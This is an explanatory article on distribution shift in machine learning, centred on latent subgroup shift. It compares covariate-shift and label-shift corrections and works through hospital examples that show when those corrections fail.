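# Latent subgroup shift: when the hidden make-up of a population changes between training and deployment

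## Training in one population and predicting in another

Supervised learning builds predictive models from examples with known answers. A hospital, for example, can gather last year's chest X-rays, label each one with the physician's diagnosis, and fit a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a new image. The usual guarantee for such a model holds only if new patients come from the same distribution as the old ones. In practice, this condition often fails. A hospital may buy a model that another hospital developed on its own patients, or still be using in January a model that it fitted in August. Researchers call the mismatch between the two distributions *dataset shift* or *distribution shift*, and correcting for it *domain adaptation*.

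Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, pose the problem with two hospitals. The first has supplied patient records with diagnoses, while the second has supplied records without diagnoses and wants the best possible predictor for its own patients. The first hospital's patients are the *source population*, with distribution $p$, and the second's are the *target population*, with distribution $q$. The *features* $X$ are everything the model receives as input (an image, a temperature, a list of blood results), and the *label* $Y$ is what it has to predict.

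A *conditional probability* is a probability within a restricted group. $p(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of each label among source patients who have the features $X$, and $p(X \mid Y)$ is the distribution of features among source patients who have the label $Y$. Anyone who knows how common each combination of features and label is can break that joint distribution up in two ways:

$$p(X, Y) = p(X)\,p(Y \mid X) = p(Y)\,p(X \mid Y).$$

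The first hospital's labelled records give information about everything in this equation. The second hospital's unlabelled records give information only about $q(X)$, but that hospital needs $q(Y \mid X)$, the probability of disease in its own patients given their features.

Without further assumptions, no method can close that gap. Suppose the two hospitals' patients have the same distribution of features, but the features that indicate illness at the first indicate health at the second, and vice versa. The second hospital's unlabelled records would look just like the first's, yet a model that was nearly always right at the first would be nearly always wrong at the second. More unlabelled records would not help, since they would only improve the estimate of $q(X)$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls the task impossible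 without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes. Something has to stay the same, usually either $p(Y \mid X)$ or $p(X \mid Y)$, which come from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution.

### Covariate shift

Statisticians call features *covariates*. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the features changes, so $q(X) \neq p(X)$, but the probability of each label given the features stays the same, so $q(Y \mid X) = p(Y \mid X)$.

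Amos Storkey gives a plausible case in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). A model predicts from a person's recent smoking habits whether that person will have lung cancer in five years. Then a public smoking ban comes in and habits change. There are fewer heavy smokers than before, but the risk that goes with a given habit is what it was. (Storkey sets passive smoking and other complications aside for the sake of the example.)

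Because $q(Y \mid X)$ is the same function as $p(Y \mid X)$, a model that reproduces $p(Y \mid X)$ exactly is already the best predictor in the target population and needs no correction. Storkey makes this point with the example of smoking, where one person's quitting does not change the risk of another who continues. A model too simple to reproduce $p(Y \mid X)$ may need correction. If the true relation is a curve and the model is a straight line, for example, the best-fitting line depends on where most of the data lie. A line that fits the source population well may be far from the curve in the region where the target population is concentrated.

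Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the standard remedy in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Each source record receives the weight $q(X)/p(X)$, the factor by which its features are more common in the target than in the source. To see why this works, write $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the loss (the penalty) when the model $f$ predicts $f(x)$ and the true label is $y$. The average loss in the target population is

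$$\sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\ell(f(x), y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x), y).$$

The left side uses the covariate shift assumption to replace the $q(y \mid x)$ in the definition of the target loss with $p(y \mid x)$. The right side multiplies and divides by $p(x)$, which gives a weighted average over source patients, whose labels are available. The weight depends only on features, so unlabelled target records are enough to estimate it. A developer can therefore minimise the target loss without target labels by minimising the weighted average, a technique called *importance weighting*. If heavy smokers make up 20 per cent of the source and 5 per cent of the target, each heavy smoker's record gets a weight of 0.25. If people who never smoked make up 50 per cent of the source and 70 per cent of the target, each of their records gets a weight of 1.4.

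Shimodaira's result supports this popular method only under certain conditions. In large samples, the ratio $q(X)/p(X)$ is the best weight if the model cannot represent the true relation, but if the model can represent it, no weighting is best. For moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between these two, and he selects them by a criterion that estimates the expected loss. Storkey goes further and treats the gain from weighting as computational. In his illustration, the weighted straight line fits the target region well and most of the source data very badly, so weighting amounts to using a simple model locally. A richer model of the whole curve would also work, but it would require calculating many parameters that no prediction for the target uses.

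Weighting also makes the model less precise. Suppose a type of patient makes up 0.1 per cent of the source and 10 per cent of the target. Each such record then has a weight of 100, and among 10,000 source patients about ten people account for a tenth of the total weight. A few unusual cases among those ten can change the whole model. If the type is missing from the source altogether, the ratio's denominator is zero and there are no records to weight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) identifies both problems, large variance and a source that does not cover the target, and describes the second as typical of the high-dimensional problems of modern machine learning. This is plausible for images, since almost no two are alike.

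Ben David, Lu and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that two tasks can look identical in the data available for training, even though reweighting greatly improves performance on one and makes it dramatically worse on the other. The covariate shift assumption is therefore not enough to justify reweighting. A developer also needs reason to think that the source covers the target well enough and that the chosen kind of model suits the problem, and it may be impossible to tell either from the training data.

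### Label shift

Under *label shift*, the frequency of the labels changes, so $q(Y) \neq p(Y)$, but the distribution of features within each label stays the same, so $q(X \mid Y) = p(X \mid Y)$. Lipton and Smola's paper opens with an example. In August a clinic fits a pneumonia model to a year of chest X-rays in which 0.1 per cent of patients have the disease, and for months the model flags about 0.1 per cent of patients. In January it flags 5 per cent. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but far more patients have it.

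An outbreak of this kind violates the covariate shift assumption. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the only feature is a cough. In an ordinary month, a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia. During an epidemic, the probability of pneumonia given a cough may be much higher, so $q(Y \mid X)$ differs from $p(Y \mid X)$.

The weight is now $q(Y)/p(Y)$, each label's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. The argument is the same as for covariate shift, with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged, but nobody can count $q(Y)$ directly because the target data have no labels. The clinic can't treat the 5 per cent as the true frequency either, because the model makes mistakes. Lipton and colleagues' method, *black box shift estimation*, uses the pattern of those mistakes to recover the true frequency.

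The clinic first runs its classifier on source patients whom it kept out of the training data, and tabulates how often each prediction goes with each true label. This table is the *confusion matrix*. The classifier's output $\hat{y}$ depends on the patient's features and on nothing else, and under label shift the features of people with pneumonia have the same distribution in January as in August. The same holds for people without pneumonia. It follows that the classifier's error rates within each label carry over to the target, and the frequency of each prediction there must satisfy

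$$q(\hat{y}) = \sum_{y} p(\hat{y} \mid y)\,q(y).$$

The clinic observes the left side by running the classifier on its January patients. It knows $p(\hat{y} \mid y)$ from the confusion matrix. This leaves one linear equation for each possible prediction, with the label frequencies $q(y)$ as the unknowns.

Suppose the classifier in the pneumonia example flags 80 per cent of patients who have pneumonia and 0.02 per cent of those who do not. In August, when 0.1 per cent of patients are ill, it flags about 0.1 per cent, as in the story. In January it flags 5 per cent, so $0.05 = 0.8\,q + 0.0002\,(1 - q)$, where $q$ is the true share of patients with pneumonia. This gives a $q$ of about 6.2 per cent, which is higher than the share flagged because the classifier misses a fifth of the cases. The weights are then about 62 for pneumonia records and 0.94 for the rest.

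With these weights, the clinic can refit the model on reweighted source data, as Lipton and colleagues propose. It can also keep the model and rescale its output, since by Bayes' rule $q(Y \mid X)$ is proportional to $p(Y \mid X)$ times $q(Y)/p(Y)$. If the August model gave a patient a 2 per cent chance of pneumonia, the rescaled figure is about 57 per cent.

The method is called "black box" because it works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. Besides label shift, it requires that every label in the target also occur in the source and that the confusion matrix be invertible. With two labels, invertible means that the classifier flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. If the rates were equal, the share of flagged patients would be the same whatever the true frequency of the disease.

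Under these conditions, Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones as both samples grow. Their error bound grows as the shift gets larger and as the classifier gets worse at telling labels apart. Rare labels also make the weights harder to estimate, even with a perfect classifier. In the pneumonia example, a source sample of 10,000 patients would contain about ten with the disease, so the clinic would have to estimate that 80 per cent from ten people. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise developers who can choose whom to label to collect equal numbers of each label.

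The experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with label shift created by resampling the classes in new proportions. The method estimated the weights accurately, and classifiers refitted with them predicted better than unweighted ones. A rival method based on kernel mean matching, which chooses weights to make the source features resemble the target features, was too slow to run on more than about 8,000 images. Because the resampling guaranteed that $p(X \mid Y)$ stayed fixed, these results are good evidence that the estimation works when label shift holds, but they don't show how often it holds in a clinic. After submitting the paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used a precursor of the basic estimator in 1966 to compare a screening test with a reference test. Lipton and colleagues added the guarantees and extended the estimator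 to inputs as complex as images.

Label shift does not change a model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), one of the most common measures of a medical model. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It depends only on how scores are distributed within the positive cases and within the negative cases, and label shift changes neither distribution. The August model would therefore have the same AUROC in January, even though its probability for the patient above would be wrong by a factor of nearly thirty. Rescaling corrects the probabilities but keeps the patients in the same order, so it does not change the AUROC either. Under covariate shift, the AUROC can go up or down, depending on whether the target population has more of the patients who are easy to tell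 apart.

### Two causal pictures

The algebra does not determine which of the two assumptions suits a given problem. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) bases the choice on the direction of cause and effect.

If the features influence the label, as smoking influences the later risk of cancer, a change in the distribution of $X$ gives covariate shift. People in the two populations have different habits, but the biological process that leads from habit to disease is the same. If the label influences the features, as a disease produces its symptoms, a change in the distribution of $Y$ gives label shift. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of handwriting. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the page, so a program that reads digits is predicting a cause from its effect. One set of documents may contain more sevens than another, but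 people form a seven in the same way in both.

Both pictures depend on an assumption that Schölkopf and colleagues call the independence of mechanism and input. The process that turns causes into effects contains no information about how common the causes are, and a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. They find this plausible for natural mechanisms such as gene splicing, where the basic machinery may be stable across species whose genomes differ. The assumption applies only in the direction from cause to effect. When $Y$ causes $X$, both $q(X)$ and $q(Y \mid X)$ depend on how common each label is. An outbreak therefore makes the old diagnostic probabilities inaccurate, but it also changes the mix of X-rays, so unlabelled X-rays can reveal its size.

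Covariate shift and label shift make different assumptions about *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them does not change the probabilities of the other. Under covariate shift, the label is independent of the hospital a patient attends given the features, so a doctor who has the patient's full record learns nothing more about the diagnosis from knowing the hospital. Under label shift, the features are independent of the hospital given the label, so two patients with pneumonia have the same chance of any given X-ray wherever they are treated.

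Assuming the wrong kind of shift can lead to large errors. If the clinic treated its January outbreak as covariate shift, it would weight the X-rays by $q(X)/p(X)$ and refit. These weights change how much each kind of X-ray counts, but not the share of patients with the same X-ray who have pneumonia, so a sufficiently flexible model would still predict a 2 per cent risk for the patient whose risk is 57 per cent. Schölkopf and colleagues restrict their argument to one cause and one effect, with no unobserved influence on both. When there is such an influence, the covariate shift and label shift assumptions can both fail, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix.

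## A hidden mixture whose proportions change

Income can influence both what a patient's medical record contains and whether the patient falls ill. A poorer patient may see doctors less often, which leaves fewer test results in the record, and may also have a higher risk of disease than a richer patient with the same results. Hospitals often don't record income. If one hospital serves a poorer area than another, their patients differ in an unrecorded factor that affects both the medical record $X$ and the illness $Y$. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues define *latent subgroup shift* to describe differences like this.

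The assumption is that both populations consist of the same subgroups $U$ in different proportions, so $p(U) \neq q(U)$. A subgroup's *prevalence* is its share of a population. Within each subgroup, the joint distribution of $X$, $Y$ and any other variables in the data is the same in both populations, so $q(X, Y \mid U) = p(X, Y \mid U)$. The shift is *latent* if neither population's data include $U$.

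Each population then has a *mixture distribution*. Drawing a patient from it takes two steps: pick a subgroup at random, with the prevalences as probabilities, and then pick a patient at random within that subgroup. Adding up over the subgroups gives

$$p(X, Y) = \sum_u p(u)\,p(X, Y \mid u), \qquad q(X, Y) = \sum_u q(u)\,p(X, Y \mid u).$$

The two sums differ only in their weights, $p(u)$ and $q(u)$. Because the weights in each population add up to one, $k - 1$ numbers are enough to describe how a target with $k$ subgroups differs from the source. If low and high income were the only subgroups, one number would be enough.

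The hospitals cannot see this simple structure because everything they can tabulate is an average over subgroups. When the subgroup weights change, $p(X)$, $p(Y)$, $p(Y \mid X)$ and $p(X \mid Y)$ can all change. A doctor who did not know each patient's income group could therefore find different links between features and disease at the two hospitals, even though the link within each income group is the same at both.

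### Covariate shift and label shift as special cases

Suppose first that $U$ influences the label only through the features. Two generations might have different smoking habits, for example, but the same risk of cancer for any given habit. Then $p(X, Y \mid u) = p(X \mid u)\,p(Y \mid X)$. The last factor does not depend on $u$, so it comes out of the sum:

$$q(X, Y) = p(Y \mid X) \sum_u q(u)\,p(X \mid u) = p(Y \mid X)\,q(X).$$

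A change in the mix of generations changes the distribution of habits and leaves $p(Y \mid X)$ alone, which is covariate shift.

Now suppose $U$ influences the features only through the label. For example, people who have recently been near an infected person get pneumonia more often than others, but their pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray. In this case $p(X, Y \mid u) = p(Y \mid u)\,p(X \mid Y)$, and the same step gives $q(X, Y) = p(X \mid Y)\,q(Y)$, which is label shift.

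Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) draw these two cases as causal graphs in *When Shift Happens*, along with a third in which $U$ directly influences both $X$ and $Y$. They consider the third case the usual one in practice. In that case, neither $p(Y \mid X)$ nor $p(X \mid Y)$ can be factored out of the sum over $U$.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call their assumption a direct generalisation of covariate shift and label shift. For label shift this is true even with few subgroups, since the labels themselves can serve as $U$. But covariate shift allows any change in the distribution of X-ray images, and matching that would require roughly one subgroup for every distinct image. With five subgroups, $q(X)$ can change only by remixing five fixed distributions of images. A developer who replaces the covariate shift assumption with latent subgroup shift therefore no longer assumes that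 $p(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, but does assume a limit on how $p(X)$ can change.

### Who records the subgroup

If both hospitals record $U$, the developer can add it to the features. The joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ within each subgroup is the same in both populations, so $p(Y \mid X, U)$ is too, and the problem becomes ordinary covariate shift with the pair $(X, U)$ in place of $X$. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) covers the case where the source has each person's features, outcome and subgroup memberships, but the target has no individual records, only the number of people in various subgroups and some subgroup averages. The proposed method, SAGE, uses those summaries to adjust a predictor fitted to the source.

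In other cases, only the training data record the subgroup. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues expect this with sensitive demographic categories, which a developer may be able to collect for training but not when the model is in use. The developer is then in much the same position as the clinic that had pneumonia labels for August but none for January. Black box shift estimation works with $U$ in place of $Y$. The developer replaces the pneumonia classifier with one that predicts the subgroup from the features, and uses its error rates on source patients to estimate the prevalences $q(u)$. This is possible only if the subgroups differ in their features. The developer can then predict the label separately within each subgroup and average the predictions, weighting each by the probability that a target patient with those features belongs to that subgroup.

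Landeiro and Culotta studied text classification under this condition in 2016. Their hidden variable is a *confounder*, which influences both the features and the label, and they assumed that the training data included it. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) drops that assumption.

Latent subgroup shift in the strict sense covers only the case where neither population records $U$. The developer then cannot train the classifier or measure its error rates, because the source records contain only the sum over subgroups, and many different sets of subgroups can produce the same sum. To separate the subgroups, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues require two further variables from the source hospital, but not from the target hospital. The *proxy* $W$ carries noisy information about $U$, as the region where a patient lives does about income. The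 *concept* $C$, such as a physician's summary of an infection, is a variable through which $X$ is related to $Y$ within each subgroup.

### Earlier and later names

Amos Storkey described this kind of shift in 2009, in his chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. He uses the general term *source component shift* when data come from several sources with different characteristics and the proportions of those sources change between training and use. A "source" here is one of the origins of the data within a population, not the source population. If each record comes from exactly one source and nobody knows which, Storkey calls the shift *mixture component shift*, which is the same thing as latent subgroup shift. His general term also covers measurements that each combine several sources.

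Storkey and Sugiyama had applied mixtures to regression slightly earlier, in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift*. However, they used "covariate shift" to mean any difference between the training and test distributions, which is much broader than the usual meaning.

Storkey thought that source component shift might be the most common form of dataset shift. Matsuno (2025), in *Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach*, repeats this remark and adds that few researchers have studied this kind of shift. Matsuno's examples are a product that several factories supply in varying proportions and sales that depend on which customers are buying. The definition is the same weighted sum as above, but the weights vary over time and the number of components is unknown. The task is easier than the two hospitals' problem in one way, because the correct answer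 arrives after each prediction and Matsuno can use it to keep updating the weights.

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) uses Storkey's term for data from separate environments, where the environment influences both the features and the label. If each hospital is an environment, a new hospital adds a component to the mixture, which latent subgroup shift does not allow.

Most of the later names come from causal inference. Kusner, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used the term "confounders" in *Adapting to Shifts in Latent Confounders via Observed Concepts and Proxies*, an early workshop version of the paper on latent subgroups. The later version uses "subgroups" instead. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, use the name *latent shift* and take their definition from Tsai and colleagues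 (2024). They assume several source populations, each with a different distribution of $U$, and let $U$ be continuous. In their example, the unrecorded quality of a drone's manufacturing affects both the drone's measurements and how those measurements relate to its flight speed. Because quality varies by degree, the sum over subgroups becomes an integral, and it no longer makes sense to count the subgroups.

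Reddy and colleagues call a change in the distribution of an unrecorded common cause *hidden confounding shift*. They call the shift *stable* if $p(X, Y \mid U)$ stays the same, so "stable confounding shift" is their nearest equivalent to latent subgroup shift. They also have a different goal, which is to build models that work in environments from which the developer may have no data yet.

*Latent confounded shift* is nearly the opposite of latent subgroup shift, despite the similar name. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024), the distribution of $U$ stays fixed while $p(X \mid U)$ changes, possibly without limit.

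*Hidden stratification*, a term from medical imaging, means that a model does well on average in a single population but badly in a subgroup that nobody has labelled. It matters for latent subgroup shift because a model's average error in the target is $\sum_u q(u) R_u$, where $R_u$ is its average error in subgroup $u$. Each $R_u$ is the same in both populations, so a subgroup with a high error may hardly affect the average until its prevalence rises. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a model with equal errors in all subgroups keeps the same average error when the mixture changes, although another model might predict better in the target.

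### What the definition rules out

Whether a shift fits the definition depends on what counts as a subgroup. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* studies *confounding bias shift*, a change in the relation between the label $Y$ and a confounder $Z$. This shift doesn't fit the definition if the subgroups are the values of $Z$ ($U = Z$), because $p(Y \mid U)$ changes. But if $p(X \mid Y, Z)$ stays the same and each combination of $Y$ and $Z$ is treated as a separate subgroup, only the subgroup prevalences change, so the shift fits.

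The definition so far doesn't limit this kind of refinement, so we could make the hospital itself part of $U$. All source patients then belong to the subgroup "first hospital" and all target patients to "second hospital". The prevalences change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, and nothing changes within a subgroup, because no subgroup occurs in both populations. Any two populations can be described this way. The description is also useless for prediction, because the sum for the target now has only one term, $p(X, Y \mid \text{second hospital})$, and the source records contain no information about it.

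Alabdulmohsin and colleagues exclude this case by requiring *overlap*, which means that every subgroup with $q(u) > 0$ must also have $p(u) > 0$. This keeps the ratio $q(u)/p(u)$ finite, just as importance weighting needs a finite $q(X)/p(X)$. Because $U$ is hidden, nobody can check overlap by counting the patients in each subgroup, and patients from a subgroup missing from the source may have features that are common there. Even when overlap holds, a subgroup may have only ten source patients, which gives the developer little data to learn from.

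Even with overlap, the assumption rules out very little. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two hospitals where the same features indicate illness at one and health at the other, the only feature is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The first hospital's model is nearly always right but sometimes wrong, so all four combinations of answer and diagnosis occur at both hospitals. If each combination is its own subgroup, overlap holds and nothing can vary within a subgroup, so the complete reversal counts as a change in four prevalences. The second hospital's unlabelled records still contain no evidence of the reversal.

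The number of subgroups therefore needs a limit as well. For discrete data, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues require the features and the proxy each to have at least as many categories as there are subgroups, so a yes-or-no feature has too few categories for four subgroups. A continuous $U$ has no number of subgroups to limit, so other conditions on how much the recorded variables reveal about $U$ must replace this requirement.

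With few subgroups, data can contradict the assumption that $p(X, Y \mid U)$ is stable. Suppose there are two subgroups and three hospitals. At the first hospital, 20 per cent of patients have a fever and 30 per cent have a cough. At the second, 40 per cent have a fever and 50 per cent have a cough. Under the assumption, both rates change in proportion to the change in one subgroup's share of patients, so if 30 per cent of patients at the third hospital have a fever, 40 per cent must have a cough. If 60 per cent have a cough, either there are more than two subgroups or something has changed within one of them. A figure of 40 per cent would support the assumption but not prove it. As Reddy and colleagues point out, the stability is not visible in the observed data, because those data do not include $U$.

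A new disease variant with its own symptoms violates overlap. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) studies another violation, in which one combination of label and background is missing from the source. The paper proves that accurate prediction in the target is still possible under an extended version of the label shift assumption and further conditions, whose number grows with the number of labels. It does not address targets with an entirely new background, such as sky when the source has only land and water, and describes that problem as far less tractable.

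The definition also excludes a changed labelling rule. If a hospital lowers the blood sugar level at which it diagnoses diabetes, $p(Y \mid X, U)$ changes for patients near the threshold, whatever their subgroup. Reddy and colleagues' opening example, models that predict who receives food stamps, has the same problem. They explain that the data differ between American states because the eligibility rules do. Two households that differ only in their state can then have different labels, so the shift fits the definition only if the state is part of $U$, and a state absent from the training data violates overlap. In the diabetes example, if some of the source hospital's doctors already used the lower threshold, the doctor's rule can be part of $U$, and its spread to the other doctors is a change in prevalence.

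## Why the relation between features and labels changes

The relation between features and labels can differ between two populations even when it is the same within each subgroup, because a patient's features are evidence of which subgroup the patient belongs to. The probability that a patient with given features belongs to a subgroup depends on how common that subgroup is in the population.

### A weighted average whose weights move

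Take the source patients who have some particular features $x$. They come from several subgroups, so the probability of the label among them is an average over those subgroups:

$$p(Y \mid x) = \sum_u p(Y \mid x, u)\,p(u \mid x).$$

The factor $p(Y \mid x, u)$ is the probability of the label among patients in subgroup $u$ who have these features. It is the same in both populations, because everything within a subgroup is. The weight $p(u \mid x)$ is the share of patients with these features who belong to subgroup $u$, and Bayes' rule gives it as

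$$p(u \mid x) = \frac{p(u)\,p(x \mid u)}{\sum_{v} p(v)\,p(x \mid v)}.$$

The weights in this formula depend on the prevalence $p(u)$, so they generally change when the prevalences do. The formula for the target population is the same, except that $q(u)$ replaces $p(u)$. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues start from the same decomposition.

With only two subgroups, 0 and 1, the two weights add up to one, and subtracting the source average from the target average leaves a single product:

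$$q(Y \mid x) - p(Y \mid x) = \big[p(Y \mid x, U{=}1) - p(Y \mid x, U{=}0)\big]\,\big[q(U{=}1 \mid x) - p(U{=}1 \mid x)\big].$$

The gap is the difference between the two subgroups' label probabilities at $x$, multiplied by the change in subgroup 1's share of patients with features $x$. If either factor is zero, the relation at $x$ stays the same.

The second bracket is rarely zero. The odds that a patient with features $x$ belongs to subgroup 1 equal the population odds, $p(U{=}1)/p(U{=}0)$, times the likelihood ratio, $p(x \mid U{=}1)/p(x \mid U{=}0)$. The likelihood ratio is the same in both populations, so a change in prevalence multiplies the odds by the same factor for every $x$. The share therefore changes for every $x$ that occurs in both subgroups.

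The same steps work for $p(X \mid Y)$ with features and label exchanged. Patients with a given label $y$ are also a mixture of subgroups, so $p(x \mid y) = \sum_u p(x \mid y, u)\,p(u \mid y)$. The weights $p(u \mid y)$ again depend on the prevalences. With two subgroups, the change in $p(x \mid y)$ between training and deployment is the difference between $p(x \mid y, U{=}1)$ and $p(x \mid y, U{=}0)$, times the change in the share of label-$y$ patients who belong to subgroup 1.

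### A worked example

Suppose a hospital predicts a disease from one blood marker, which is either raised or normal. Its patients belong to two unrecorded groups, 0 and 1. Group 1 makes up 20 per cent of the source population and 80 per cent of the target population. The marker is raised in 30 per cent of group 0 and 60 per cent of group 1.

In group 0, the probability of disease is 0.8 with a raised marker and 0.1 with a normal one. In group 1, disease is slightly less likely with a raised marker (0.3) than with a normal one (0.4). These figures give the following numbers for 1,000 patients from each population.

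| Group | Marker | Probability of disease | Source patients | Source patients with disease | Target patients | Target patients with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | raised | 0.8 | 240 | 192 | 60 | 48 |
| 0 | normal | 0.1 | 560 | 56 | 140 | 14 |
| 1 | raised | 0.3 | 120 | 36 | 480 | 144 |
| 1 | normal | 0.4 | 80 | 32 | 320 | 128 |

The hospitals see only the totals for each marker result. Among patients with a raised marker, the probability of disease falls from 0.633 (228 of 360) in the source to 0.356 (192 of 540) in the target. Among patients with a normal marker, it rises from 0.138 (88 of 640) to 0.309 (142 of 460).

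The formula for two subgroups gives the same changes. Among patients with a raised marker, group 1's share rises from 1/3 to 8/9. The risk for these patients is 0.5 lower in group 1 than in group 0, so the probability falls by $0.5 \times 5/9$, or about 0.28. Among patients with a normal marker, group 1's share rises from 1/8 to 16/23. Their risk is 0.3 higher in group 1, so the probability rises by about 0.17. In both cases, the odds of belonging to group 1 rise by a factor of 16.

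The distribution of the marker within each label changes too. The share of patients with a raised marker falls from 0.722 to 0.575 among those with the disease and rises from 0.193 to 0.523 among those without it. So neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the change.

The frequency of the disease hardly changes. It affects 31 per cent of group 0 and 34 per cent of group 1, so the overall figure rises only from 31.6 to 33.4 per cent. But the marker becomes nearly useless, with its AUROC falling from 0.764 to 0.526, whereas label shift would have left it unchanged. A hospital that compared the two populations only by how common the disease is would miss this. A correction could repair the probabilities but not the AUROC, because a raised marker still goes with the higher risk in the target, so the source model already ranks patients in the best possible order.

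### What the standard corrections predict

If the target hospital assumes covariate shift, it weights each source patient by $q(X)/p(X)$. The weight is $0.54/0.36 = 1.5$ for a raised marker and $0.46/0.64$, about 0.72, for a normal one. Patients with the same marker result get the same weight whether or not they have the disease, so the weighting doesn't change the disease rate for either result. Among patients with a raised marker, the 228 cases count as 342 and the 360 patients as 540, so the rate is still 0.633.

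If the hospital assumes label shift, it can use black box shift estimation, with a raised marker as the classifier's positive prediction. It knows from the source that the marker is raised in 0.722 of patients with the disease and 0.193 of patients without it, and it observes a raised marker in 0.54 of target patients. Writing $r$ for the unknown frequency of the disease, it solves

$$0.54 = 0.722\,r + 0.193\,(1 - r),$$

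and gets 0.657, almost twice the true value of 0.334. The method takes it for granted that only 19 per cent of healthy patients have a raised marker, so it attributes the extra raised markers to disease. In fact 52 per cent of healthy target patients have one, because most of them belong to group 1.

Cases in the source then get a weight of about 2.08 ($0.657/0.316$) and healthy patients a weight of about 0.50. The resulting prediction for a patient with a raised marker is 0.877.

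| | Raised marker | Normal marker | Expected share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the target | 0.356 | 0.309 | 0.334 |
| Uncorrected model | 0.633 | 0.138 | 0.405 |
| Covariate-shift correction | 0.633 | 0.138 | 0.405 |
| Label-shift correction | 0.877 | 0.397 | 0.657 |

For patients with a raised marker, the label-shift correction is much worse than no correction. Among 540 such patients, the corrected model predicts 474 cases and the uncorrected model predicts 342, while the actual number is 192. The correction does better for patients with a normal marker, where its predicted probability of 0.397 is closer to the truth than the uncorrected 0.138. Over all target patients, though, the correction raises the average squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities from 0.055 to 0.151.

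A figure of 0.877 is impossible under latent subgroup shift. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so no mixture of the two groups can give a probability above 0.8 for a raised marker. The hospital can't notice the error because it doesn't know the 0.8 limit.

A better estimate of the disease frequency would not fix the method either. If the hospital knew that the true frequency was 0.334 and rescaled its predictions accordingly, it would predict 0.652 for a raised marker, which is still slightly worse than leaving the predictions unchanged.

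The hospital can't tell which assumption is wrong from the data it has. It has a labelled source sample and knows that 54 per cent of target patients have a raised marker. Covariate shift, label shift and the true mixture all fit those data exactly, but they give different risks for a patient with a raised marker: 0.633, 0.877 and 0.356 respectively. Weighting each source patient by $q(u)/p(u)$ would give the right answer, but that requires knowing each patient's group. In a simulation with a hidden subgroup, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that neither standard correction beat the uncorrected model.

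### When the relation survives a change in the mixture

The decomposition also shows when $p(Y \mid X)$ stays the same although the prevalences change.

Covariate shift is one case where the relation between features and labels stays the same. Here $p(Y \mid x, u)$ is the same for every subgroup $u$, so changing the subgroup weights does not change $p(Y \mid x)$. In the extreme case, the features completely determine the label, and every subgroup has the same label probability, 0 or 1, at each $x$.

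Another is that the features reveal the subgroup. If each $x$ occurs in only one subgroup, the weight of that subgroup is 1 in both populations. An X-ray image might show which scanner produced it, for example. If the scanner is the hidden subgroup, a model flexible enough to recognise it has in effect learned a separate relation for each scanner, and a change in how often the hospital uses each one does no harm. (This supposes that the training data contain enough images from each scanner.)

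With three or more subgroups, the effects of changes in their shares can also cancel. Suppose subgroups A, B and C make up 25, 50 and 25 per cent of the source and 40, 20 and 40 per cent of the target. The marker is raised in 60 per cent of A and C and in 30 per cent of B. With a raised marker, the risks of disease in A, B and C are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and with a normal marker they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A and C are equally common in both populations and have raised markers equally often, so at either marker level their average risk equals B's. The probability of disease is therefore 0.5 for a raised marker and 0.2 for a normal one in both populations, although the share of patients with a raised marker goes from 45 to 54 per cent. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in practice, but partial cancellation need not be, so a large change in the mixture can do less damage than its size suggests.

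A change in prevalence can also alter $p(Y \mid X)$ while leaving $p(X)$ the same. This happens when the features are independent of the subgroup, so that $p(u \mid x)$ is just $p(u)$. In a variant of the worked example where the marker is equally common in both groups and the risks are unchanged, the probability of disease with a raised marker would fall from 0.70 to 0.40. The target hospital's unlabelled records would still have the same distribution as the source's, so the weights $q(X)/p(X)$ would all equal 1.

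These cases are a useful check on a section of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' paper that derives the error of each standard correction. For covariate shift, the error before squaring is

$$p(Y \mid x) - q(Y \mid x) = \sum_u p(Y \mid x, u)\,p(u \mid x)\left[1 - \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\frac{q(u)}{p(u)}\right].$$

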